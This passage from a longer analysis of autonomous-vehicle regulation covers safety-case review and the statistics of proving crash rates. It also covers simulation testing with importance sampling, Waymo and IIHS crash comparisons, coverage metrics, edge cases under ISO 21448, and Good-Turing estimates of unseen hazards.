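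The Alliance doubts that there are enough such assessors. It told NHTSA that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft GTR calls for. It also noted that the draft sets no time limit for approval, no procedure for disagreements and no right of appeal. It prefers that NHTSA review documents, audit companies and concentrate on vehicles already in use.

The Alliance's members have an interest in this conclusion because they would have to submit to the assessments. The shortage is still plausible, since the few people who can validate a driving simulator can usually earn more by building one. But it is less convincing as a reason to wait until after deployment, because an auditor who investigates a fleet after a crash needs the same expertise as one who reads the safety case beforehand. If expertise is scarce, checking later only means the public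 uses the vehicles before anyone qualified has looked at the evidence.

Independent review is harder to arrange than expert review. The draft GTR required an independent review but did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the people they review, and argues that outsiders would be hard to find and would see trade secrets. AAMVA wants third-party review, NHTSA approval before deployment, regular updates to the safety case, and summaries published by makers.

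Companies have good reason to use internal reviewers, who know the system best and can catch problems early. But their employer loses money every month a launch is delayed. The same problem exists in a milder form when the maker chooses and pays an external reviewer. Having the authority choose the reviewer and bill the maker would remove much of it. Someone would also have to decide who is liable if a reviewer accepts a safety case and the vehicle then hurts somebody, a question the Alliance raises.

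### Secrecy, lawsuits and systems that nobody can explain

Safety cases are also hard to compare because each maker organises its evidence differently and keeps most of it confidential. The Alliance asks that assessors judge each vehicle only against the regulation, uninfluenced by what they learned from a competitor's documents.

Companies have good reason to protect their designs, but a strict version of this rule would keep assessors from using much of their experience. Suppose four makers have analysed what happens when low sun blinds a camera while a motorcycle cuts in, and a fifth has not. An assessor who has read all five safety cases should ask the fifth maker about it, and can do so without revealing anyone's solution.

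The Alliance also worries about lawsuits. In US courts, an injured person's lawyers could obtain the safety case and quote the doubts in it against the manufacturer. The draft's requirement that an ADS "shall not cause collisions" would add to the risk, because almost any crash could look like a breach. The Alliance asks for limits on using internal safety analyses as admissions in court.

There is some merit in legally protecting what engineers write in a safety case. A safety case is most useful when engineers write down what they are unsure about, and they will write less if each doubt could expose their employer to a lawsuit. But such protection may make it harder for victims to prove that a company knew about a danger. Fixed tests avoid this conflict because they record passes and failures rather than engineers' doubts.

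A newer difficulty is that some makers can't fully explain their own systems. Japan told the UN drafting group in October 2026 that end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does all the driving, may respond flexibly and cost less to deploy. But it said it is hard to see how these systems reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the problems first, then considering whether these systems need their own requirements.

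The maker of a modular system can argue that one component detects the motorcycle, another predicts its path and a third applies the brakes, and can support each claim separately. An end-to-end system can't be divided this way, so its safety case has to rely more heavily on test results, and the choice of tests matters more. A fixed test treats both kinds of system alike, but it reveals no more than a safety case does about how a system whose workings are unexplained will behave in situations between the tested ones.

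Makers may also buy the whole ADS from a supplier. In October 2026, UK officials considered letting authorities approve an ADS separately from the vehicle, as they already do with parts such as tyres and lights. A supplier could then have one independent audit instead of one for each model. But a system that brakes well in a car might brake badly in a heavier van, and the supplier might withhold information that the vehicle maker needs. The officials therefore suggested sharing the assessment of the management system but still validating the ADS in each vehicle.

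### Using a fixed test to check a safety case

A regulator can use both methods. A short test that is the same for every maker can expose a bad safety case with little effort, but it can't replace a good one. Suppose a maker claims that its taxi handles ordinary cut-ins. If the taxi hits the dummy car in a cut-in test, the claim is false, however good the argument looked. If the taxi misses the dummy car, the claim has passed one check, and the regulator still has to assess the rest of the argument.

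The UN rules leave room for countries to agree on a common set of confirmatory tests for city taxis and another for motorway lorries, with exact gaps and speeds drawn afresh each time. Each maker would still have to make its own safety case for everything outside the set. The common results would also help authorities guard against lenient assessors elsewhere, since they could see whether a taxi approved abroad had passed the same cut-in tests as one approved at home.

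Even the Alliance, which opposes approval before deployment, suggests a limited version. It proposes that NHTSA use voluntary standards or its existing vehicle-rating programme for a threshold assessment, which other countries might one day accept in return for similar treatment of their own vehicles.

A common test would be particularly useful when software changes. The Alliance warns that extensive documentation can slow updates. An October 2026 proposal from the Netherlands would regulate AI through a company's management processes, partly to avoid reapproving each new model version. As with California's permits, this would let makers fix faults faster, but a fix for one situation can make the vehicle worse in another. The maker could run the common test on every new version overnight in simulation, and the authority could repeat a few cases on a track, without reopening the whole safety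 case.

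## How many miles show a low crash rate

An authority that approves a taxi based on a safety case may still want to know how often the taxi will crash. The most direct way to find out is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. The distance has to be long because human drivers crash so seldom that even a vehicle that crashes much more often than they do could easily finish a short test without crashing.

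### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a taxi crashes at an average rate of *r* per mile, and every mile carries the same risk. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a crash is

P(no crash) = *e*⁻ʳⁿ

To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *r*, a tester needs a distance that a taxi with rate *r* would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing cleanly. Setting *e*⁻ʳⁿ to 0.05 makes *rn* almost exactly 3, so

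*n* ≈ 3 / *r*

Liu and colleagues use a figure of about 3 crashes per million miles for human drivers in Michigan. At that rate, an autonomous taxi would need to drive about a million miles without a crash to show that it does no worse. Deaths are far rarer, so the same comparison for deaths takes many more miles. In *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that autonomous vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

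The formula also gives an upper limit on the crash rate of a vehicle that has not crashed. If a taxi drove without a crash for the 50,000 miles that California requires before driverless testing, the state could be 95 per cent confident only that the taxi's crash rate was below 60 per million miles, which is 20 times the Michigan rate.

One crash during the test raises the distance needed from 3/*r* to 4.7/*r*, and a second raises it to 6.3/*r*. One death would therefore extend the 275 million miles to about 435 million.

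### Why an improvement takes far longer to prove

A vehicle that is somewhat safer than human drivers will probably still be involved in at least one death over 275 million miles. At the human fatality rate, about three people would die in that distance. At a rate 20 per cent lower, the average would be 2.4 deaths, and the chance of none would be 9 per cent.

The tester therefore has to compare counts of deaths, and counts vary by luck. A count that averages *x* typically varies by about √*x* either way. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer vehicle about 43. That gap is just large enough to show a real difference with 95 per cent confidence, but half the time luck would make it smaller and the test would prove nothing. For an 80 per cent chance of success, Kalra and Paddock need

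*n* = 6.2 × (1 − *A*) / (*A*² × *H*)

where *H* is the human rate and *A* is the improvement, here 0.2. The answer is 11 billion miles. Because the formula divides by the square of the improvement, small gains are very expensive to prove, and a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
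| Miles without one, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these distances are optimistic, because the company will change its software during the test and the early miles will measure the safety of an older version. The human death rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A regulator could ask for less, such as evidence that the vehicle is not much worse than people, but Kalra and Paddock conclude that no company can prove a low death rate by test driving before it releases a vehicle.

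### Making danger common and correcting for it

A tester can use importance sampling in a simulator, making dangerous events happen far more often than they do on the road and then giving each resulting crash less weight.

Suppose that another driver cuts in sharply on one lap in 1,000, that the taxi crashes in a fifth of those cut-ins, and that it never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is 0.0002 per lap, so 1,000 ordinary laps would probably contain no crash. If the tester instead stages a sharp cut-in on half the laps, 1,000 laps will contain about 500 cut-ins and about 100 crashes.

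Each of those laps was 500 times as likely in the test as on the road, so each crash is weighted by 1/500, or 0.002. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 500,000 laps to produce 100 crashes and measure the rate about as precisely.

In general, if a lap has probability *p* in normal traffic and *q* in the test, the estimator is

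crash rate per lap = (1/*n*) × Σ *c* × (*p*/*q*)

where *c* is 1 for a lap that ends in a crash and 0 for any other. Over enough laps, the estimate is right whichever dangers the tester amplifies, provided that the test can still produce every kind of crash that normal traffic can.

However, the estimate becomes erratic if the tester chooses the dangers poorly. In the example, laps without a sharp cut-in are half as common in the test as on the road, so each has a weight of about 2. If the taxi had an unsuspected fault and crashed on one of these laps, that crash would add 0.002 to the estimate, ten times as much as all the other crashes combined. The tester would then need many more laps to find out whether the crash was a fluke or a sign of the taxi's main weakness.

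### Autoware in simulated traffic

Liu and colleagues used importance sampling in the Driving Intelligence Test, the companion to their licensing test. They simulated the Mcity track, which has six signalled intersections and three roundabouts, and tested Autoware on it among other cars.

Simulated drivers in standard traffic models don't crash, so the team gave each one a small chance, at every moment, of failing to notice a car, a traffic light or a sign for a while. The simulator then identifies the car that poses the greatest threat to Autoware. It multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre that car might make by the chance of it causing a crash, using a model of a human driver in Autoware's place. It makes the threatening manoeuvres up to 3,000 times as likely, but caps their probability at 10 per cent at intersections and 1 per cent elsewhere. The other cars drive normally. The weight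 for the lap is the product of the corrections at every step.

After about 3,500 laps, the team estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, or once every 330 miles. Its crashes included head-on, sideswipe, side-impact and rear-end collisions. When the team ran Autoware in a real Lincoln on the physical track among virtual cars, it also crashed in various ways. Once, a virtual car ran a red light, and Autoware slowed down but hit it.

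Autoware crashes so often that estimating its crash rate hardly requires importance sampling. Ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. For a vehicle that crashes as rarely as a human driver, it would take 33 million miles, so importance sampling could greatly reduce the computing needed. The Autoware trial doesn't show how precise the estimate would be for such a vehicle.

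The team also says the test uncovered three faults that would have been hard to find with preset scenarios. In one, another car edged slightly into a small roundabout, Autoware began to plan a new path around that car, and an error left Autoware stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a tester would have been unlikely to stage it. Autoware's developers fixed the error after the team reported it.

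The other two faults are weaker evidence for the method. Autoware did not yield to aggressive drivers in roundabouts, but it had already failed the licensing test's scenario in which another car joins its roundabout. It also stopped on a green light, but its manual listed the cause as a known limitation. Continuous traffic still exposed all three faults without anyone looking for them, which is useful when testing a system whose manual discloses fewer limitations.

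Liu and colleagues' crash rate excludes laps on which Autoware got stuck, although a car stuck in a real roundabout is a hazard to everyone behind it. The rate also includes no crashes caused by poor detection, because the team bypassed detection here too.

### Whether the simulated traffic has the right dangers

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the test and the model of normal traffic, but not for errors in the model itself. If sharp cut-ins happen on one lap in 200 in real traffic but on one in 1,000 in the model, the estimate in the example will be five times too low. Running more laps would narrow the margin of error around that estimate without correcting it.

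Liu and colleagues checked their model against Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers. The simulated mix of crash types and locations also resembled that of Ann Arbor, where Mcity is.

This agreement shows that the team adjusted the model successfully, but it is limited evidence that the model is accurate, because they had used the same records to set how often simulated drivers fail to notice things. A stronger check would be to set the error rates with one city's data and predict another city's crashes, or to compare the simulated near-misses with recorded ones not used in the adjustment. It is also unclear whether a short circuit full of intersections and roundabouts should have the same crash rate per mile as Michigan's roads.

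Two models can also match the same crash totals and be dangerous in different ways. All the mistakes in this model come from inattention, but a real driver may see the driverless taxi and cut in anyway, expecting it to brake. If the model never produces that behaviour, no lap contains it, and weighting the laps cannot account for it. If such drivers cause one crash per million miles, a taxi that the test rates at one crash per million miles would really have two, and running 3.5 million laps instead of 3,500 would not reveal the difference.

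None of this changes the conclusion for Autoware, because the model would have to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 for Autoware to be as safe as a human driver. But if a taxi appears 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a modest error in the estimated frequency of one dangerous event could reverse the conclusion.

### Counting the crashes of real fleets

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, autonomous vehicles had driven too few miles for a direct comparison of injuries or deaths. Google's fleet of 55 vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles with test drivers aboard and had been in 11 crashes. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to its own safety data.

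*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison by crash type. The researchers, from Waymo, divided the crashes in 56.7 million driverless miles into 11 types and compared their rates with those of human drivers. The reduction was largest for crashes between vehicles at intersections, and for those that set off an airbag, its confidence interval is 76 to 98 per cent. Rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and single vehicles were also lower by statistically significant amounts. No type had a significantly higher rate than for human drivers.

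Waymo has since applied the same method to its larger total. The table shows crashes with any reported injury, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
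| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. This figure is based on about 183 crashes, so chance would shift it by only about 3 percentage points either way.

Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. They include crashes in which a taxi is hit from behind, which Waymo left out of its collision count before deployment. The other driver may be legally at fault in many of these, but a taxi that brakes unexpectedly can still help cause them.

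### Which human drivers to compare with

The size of the reduction depends on the human crash rate, which nobody knows exactly because people don't report all their crashes to the police. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to 3.77 per million miles to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be 74 per cent.

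Location matters more. Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the areas where its taxis drive most, and leaves out motorways. On this basis, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56. A single national benchmark would have understated the improvement in one city or overstated it in the other. The adjustment can't account for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

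A fleet's crash rate should be compared with the human rate of crashed vehicles, not crashes, because a fleet's record counts its own vehicles. In 2022, the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would be 32 per cent above the first rate but 24 per cent below the second. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 190 per 100 million miles counts crashes, so it would be too strict a benchmark for a fleet.

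The average driver is also a low standard, but Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. In the Swiss Re study, the researchers used insurance records to compare Waymo with a higher standard, people driving the newest cars, which have more safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers and 92 per cent fewer than drivers in general. So newer cars account for little of the difference, although those drivers still include inattentive people.

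### An outside check

Waymo employees produced much of this evidence, so a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, is particularly useful. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

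To make the records comparable, the IIHS researchers read 736 federal reports of automated-vehicle crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 per cent of them to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The size of the reduction depends heavily on that judgement. If they had put the share at 30 per cent, and Waymo's count had risen in proportion, the reduction would have been 57 per cent.

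Waymo's crash rate also varied by city. It was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent above the human rate, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Some of the reduction in injuries may therefore come from driving on slower streets.

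None of this is much help in judging other companies. They must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that files reports. If a small share of a system's crashes happen at intersections, that suggests it handles intersections well relative to everything else. But the mix doesn't show how often a company's vehicles crash, because doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave it unchanged.

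### What the miles can't yet show about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, this distance would only just be enough to show a lower rate, and with one death it would not be enough. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and counts deaths together with serious injuries.

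Waymo had three crashes on that combined measure, where the benchmark predicts about 58. If we allow for chance in the three and treat the 58 as exact, the reduction is between 85 and 99 per cent. The count of three could rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and doesn't always have the reports when it publishes.

Deaths have probably fallen too, since the software doesn't drive drunk or speed. But the ratio of deaths to serious injuries may differ between software and human drivers. A fault that appears once in 100 million miles and is usually fatal would barely affect the injury figures. Waymo has simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Humans caused all of these crashes, so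 the simulations couldn't reveal fatal crashes that only software would cause.

Waymo may soon have direct evidence that its fleet's death rate is below the old national average. No more than one death in 435 million miles would be enough to show this. If the fleet's true rate is 80 per cent below that average, it has about a 75 per cent chance of achieving this. Waymo added roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 435 million in the spring of 2027. A comparison with deaths on the same city streets would be fairer, and might need more or fewer miles.

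### Evidence that arrives after approval

All of this evidence comes from taxis already driving among the public. Waymo relies on its safety case to decide whether a new version of the software is ready, and treats this evidence as a later check on that decision. The totals also combine every version that Waymo has used. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, it would have about seven in its first 5 million miles, instead of three or four. The fleet drives that far in about nine days, but three or four extra crashes could easily be chance, and they would barely change the overall rate across 271 million miles.

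Kalra and Paddock expected that some uncertainty would remain at launch whatever tests a company ran, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. Waymo's benchmark gives a rough idea of how large a pilot would have to be. If a new company's taxis had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, they would have about a 75 per cent chance of getting through 1.3 million miles with at most one such crash, which would be few enough to show that they do better than people. A hundred taxis each driving 200 miles a day would cover that distance in about nine weeks, and a regulator could hold the fleet at that size until then. The same fleet would need about 60 years to show the same thing about deaths.

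## Coverage, and situations that are rare or new

A company launching its first driverless taxis has a set of tests but no fleet record to show a regulator. The regulator will want to know what share of the situations the taxis will encounter is represented in the tests. This share is called coverage, and it can be almost any number, depending on how the company counts situations.

Suppose the taxis will drive in one city, by day and night, in dry and wet weather. The company has a list of 20 scenarios and runs 300 tests, all on dry days. In this invented example, the same tests score anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent:

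| Coverage of | What the company counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario list | Scenarios with at least one test (20 of 20) | 100% |
| Crash types | Share of the city's crashes whose type is on the list | 70% |
| Expected driving | Share of the taxis' miles that will be on dry days | 50% |
| The ODD | Combinations of weather and light with a test (1 of 4) | 25% |
| Parameter ranges | Combinations of gap, speed and so on with a test (300 of 3,000) | 10% |

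The company could truthfully advertise 100 per cent coverage even though a critic could correctly put it at 10 per cent. Liu and colleagues reported 71.5 per cent coverage for the Michigan driving test, measured by crash type. They accept that their 14 scenarios may not represent all the city driving in Autoware's operational design domain (ODD).

Coverage of parameter ranges also depends on how finely the company divides them. If cut-in gaps run from 5 to 30 metres and the company uses bands of 5 metres, five tests can cover every band. With bands of 1 metre, the same five tests cover 20 per cent of the bands. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, say that the choice of band width is arbitrary, which limits how far anyone can trust coverage scores.

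Combinations make the problem worse. Three tests, on a dry day, at a wet dusk and on a foggy night, include every kind of weather and every time of day, but only three of the nine pairs. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for scoring tests run in AI-generated driving simulations, blends the two counts:

coverage = *α* × (average coverage of single conditions) + (1 − *α*) × (coverage of pairs)

With *α* at 0.5, the three tests score 67 per cent. With *α* at 0.9, they score 93 per cent.

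### Coverage of recorded and simulated traffic

The same disagreement between measures appears in real data. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, used drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. Their software picked out ten kinds of scenario, such as cut-ins, and added 18 tags, such as whether a lorry was nearby. Every kind of scenario had at least ten examples with every tag, so coverage by tags was 100 per cent. But only about 75 per cent of the moments in the recordings belonged to any of the ten kinds.

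Nothing on the list was happening in the missing quarter, and adding one more kind, "no vehicle ahead", would bring the score to 100 per cent. That is a reasonable addition, but de Gelder and colleagues point out that a category as broad as "driving on a motorway" would raise the score just as well and could leave out what the other vehicles were doing.

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) compares 17,000 traffic scenes recorded in six US cities with 2,050 scenes from the simulator CARLA. It represents each scene as a graph, with a point for each road user and lines for relations such as "following", and searches the graphs for 18 common patterns.

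| Pattern | Recorded scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle follows another, nobody else close | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| A vehicle cuts out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |

The simulated traffic had many examples of the simplest pattern and very few of the harder ones. It also had gaps within patterns, such as too few vehicles in the next lane moving at 12 to 15 m/s. The researchers' script generated the traffic, so the result reflects that script more than CARLA. A company that ran a million miles in traffic like this would still have tested very few cut-outs at intersections.

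Zhao and colleagues argue that even 100 per cent coverage leaves the risk unknown. Coverage gives a range of gaps that the taxi meets every hour the same weight as one it meets once a year, and either range counts as covered after one passed test.

### Three things called edge cases

When a self-driving taxi makes a mistake, its maker often blames an "edge case". *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) notes that definitions of the related term "corner case" vary and often rely on examples. People use these terms for at least three different things.

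Some rare events are of a known kind. For example, another car might cut in 2 metres ahead of the taxi while travelling 10 m/s slower. Few drivers will ever see this, but engineers know about cut-ins and can simulate them at any severity they like.

A rare situation can be made up of common things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a driverless taxi approaching a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the taxi should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the taxi should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any decent set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they relate to each other.

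**A kind that nobody listed.** Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations where drivers must give way to fighter jets.

DGITM, the French transport directorate, finds out what a list lacks by trying to describe a new scenario with the existing terms. For the jet, engineers only need to add a value under "type of road user". For the construction worker, they may need to add a yes-or-no question, "is the pole fixed?", which doubles the number of possible combinations.

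Whether something is an edge case therefore depends on the list, or on the training data, as much as on how often it occurs on the road. Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, even if it is common on the road. For example, a system trained only in summer may have had no training examples of people in heavy parkas.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, the standard for equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough, sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous for the particular vehicle. The examples here are invented.

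| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an ordinary cut-in that the taxi handles | Area 2: low sun hides a motorcycle from the camera, and the engineers know it |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a man in a bear costume whom the taxi would treat as a pedestrian | Area 3: a mirrored lorry in which the taxi would see an empty road |

Engineers deal with area 2 by improving the vehicle or restricting where it drives. They try to shrink area 3 by finding the scenarios in it, which moves those scenarios into area 2. According to DGITM, crash records help identify scenarios for area 2, and the usual way to explore area 3 is to go out and drive.

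Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the vehicle. The mirrored lorry may be harmless to a taxi with radar. ISO (2022) uses the term "triggering condition" for the feature of a scenario that sets off a weakness, such as a road sign that an emergency braking system mistakes for a vehicle. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of ways to produce scenarios for the standard, treats a scenario as known if somebody has observed it, stored it in a database or designed it from expertise. Nobody knows how the vehicle will behave in an unknown scenario, so the review generally treats such a scenario as one that may or may not be hazardous.

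Under the standard, makers should evaluate the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazards. This is difficult because nobody can count the scenarios in area 3. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) observe in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that it is always possible to find a new type of scenario. A second edition of the standard was at the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/WD 21448*.

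### Estimating what nobody has seen

Nobody can list the unseen kinds of event, but a log of past events gives an estimate of how often new ones will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good-Turing rule is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (events seen)

In a hypothetical example, a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and staff have sorted them into kinds, 40 of which have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 40/10,000, or 0.4 per cent, so a new kind should appear roughly once every 250 events.

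Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, describes a form of cross-validation that makes the rule easier to believe. If we remove one event from the log, its kind will be missing from the other 9,999 only if the fleet has seen that kind once. If we do this for each event in turn, 40 of the 10,000 would have been of a kind new to the fleet.

Software testers use the rule when they feed a program millions of automatically generated inputs to find security holes. *STADS* (2018) treats the result as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a hole, since most new behaviour is harmless. Likewise, the chance that the taxi's next unusual event is both new and dangerous should be at most about 0.4 per cent.

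*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) discusses mathematically guaranteed limits on the error that depend only on the number of events. These limits are too loose to be of much use for events this rare. For 10,000 events, the tighter limit allows a typical error of about one percentage point, more than twice the estimate. The usual error is much smaller when few kinds of event have occurred only once, but this is only an approximation.

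The rule depends on events being independent draws from a pattern that doesn't change. A new city or season changes the pattern. If the 10,000 events came from a Phoenix summer, the 0.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to Boston in January. In the first snowy week there, 30 of 200 events, or 15 per cent, might be new. The fleet's operator should start a separate log for Boston instead of adding Boston's events to the old one.

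A street festival violates the assumption that events are independent. It might produce 50 similar events in an afternoon, making that kind of event look familiar even though the fleet has seen only one festival. The number of kinds seen only once also depends on how staff sort events, and it will be higher if they split "animal in the road" into dogs, deer and geese.

The most serious gap is that the log can miss events, so the estimate covers only surprises that the taxi detected or a person noticed. If the taxi drives under a sagging power line without reacting, for example, the log may not record it.

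### The heavy tail

Finding hazards on the road and fixing them works well if a few hazards cause most of the danger. It works badly if the danger comes from a vast number of hazards that are each extremely rare, which statisticians call a heavy tail. Consider two taxis that each meet a dangerous surprise once in 100,000 miles:

| | Taxi A | Taxi B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 10 | 100,000 |
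| Each arises once in | 1 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Together they arise once in | 100,000 miles | 100,000 miles |
| Different hazards met in 10 million miles | 10 | About 100 |
| Surprises after fixing those | None | One in 100,100 miles |

Each taxi meets an unexpected hazard about 100 times in the 10 million miles. Taxi A meets each of its hazards about ten times, and its engineers can fix all the faults they expose. Taxi B almost never meets the same hazard twice, so its engineers fix ten times as many faults as Taxi A's, but the taxi is hardly any safer.

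In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined 100,000 different surprises that each arise once every 100 billion miles, which together amount to one surprise every million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal about 1 per cent of them, and fixing those would lengthen the average interval between surprises to only 1.01 million miles.

Faults in ordinary software seem to have a heavy tail. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one five-year bug prevents as many failures as fixing 1,000 of these. A tester who looks for bizarre scenarios may therefore fix many faults but prevent few crashes.

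Makers who follow ISO 21448 could face high costs if there is a heavy tail of hazards, meaning many different hazards that are each rare. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that it may cost too much to find enough of the unknown hazards to be highly confident of safety before deployment, even if all the evidence about known hazards is good.

It is less certain that driving has such a tail, and Koopman put a question mark after the term on the slide. The Good-Turing rule offers a way to check, because it estimates the chance that the next hazard will be new from the share of recorded hazards that have appeared only once. That estimate is close to zero for Taxi A, whose log has hardly any such hazards, and close to 100 per cent for Taxi B, whose log has almost nothing else. A regulator could ask a company for this figure without asking what the hazards were.

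The arithmetic also assumes that each fix removes only one hazard. If 30,000 of Taxi B's hazards are different objects lying in the road, from mattresses to ladders, teaching it to brake for any solid object in its lane would remove them all. Taxi B would then meet a surprise about once every 143,000 miles. The argument is also only about how slowly the total falls. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes suggests that the total can be small even if rare hazards make up most of what is left.

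### Generating rare scenarios

If rare hazards occur too seldom in road testing, engineers can try to produce them in a simulator. The 2023 review of scenario generation found that different techniques produce scenarios in different parts of the ISO 21448 table. Experts mostly write down hazards they already know. Software that combines ordinary elements produces both safe and hazardous scenarios, some of them unknown. Optimisation software repeatedly adjusts the gap and speeds to make the simulated taxi do worse, so it mostly finds hazardous scenarios. Both kinds of software produce artificial scenarios, so somebody has to check that they could happen. A search that rewards only crashes may settle on a driver who deliberately rams the taxi.

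Techniques that learn from recorded traffic, including generative AI models, tend to produce more realistic scenarios. Engineers usually limit these to the vehicle's ODD, which *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes as a way to keep the search relevant. But this limit leaves out conditions that a taxi can still meet. If the ODD excludes floods and a storm fills an underpass halfway through a trip, the taxi still has to respond sensibly. De Gelder and colleagues similarly note that a vehicle has to be safe in the conditions it actually encounters, and that researchers still need a way to measure how much of those conditions the ODD covers.

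Researchers then need to judge the quality of a generated set of scenarios. *WM-Cov* scores a set on where its scenarios take place, how the road users interact, the level of risk, the behaviour, the type of failure, and whether the result is valid as evidence. Validity matters because a generated world can contain events that are impossible on a real road, such as a car vanishing just before impact. A high score shows that the set is varied, but it isn't evidence that a real taxi would fail in the same cases.

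The error that left Autoware stuck at a simulated roundabout is still the best example of generated traffic exposing a real software bug, but it doesn't show how closely generated failures match the ones a fleet will have.

To measure that, a company could freeze its set of generated failures before launch and compare it with the failures that later occur on the road. Suppose the set contains 200 failures, the fleet then has 40, and ten of the 40 resemble something in the set. The set covered 25 per cent of the real failures. Only ten of the 200 occurred, but that is a weaker criticism of the set, because a failure that arises once in 10 billion miles can be a real possibility and still never appear.

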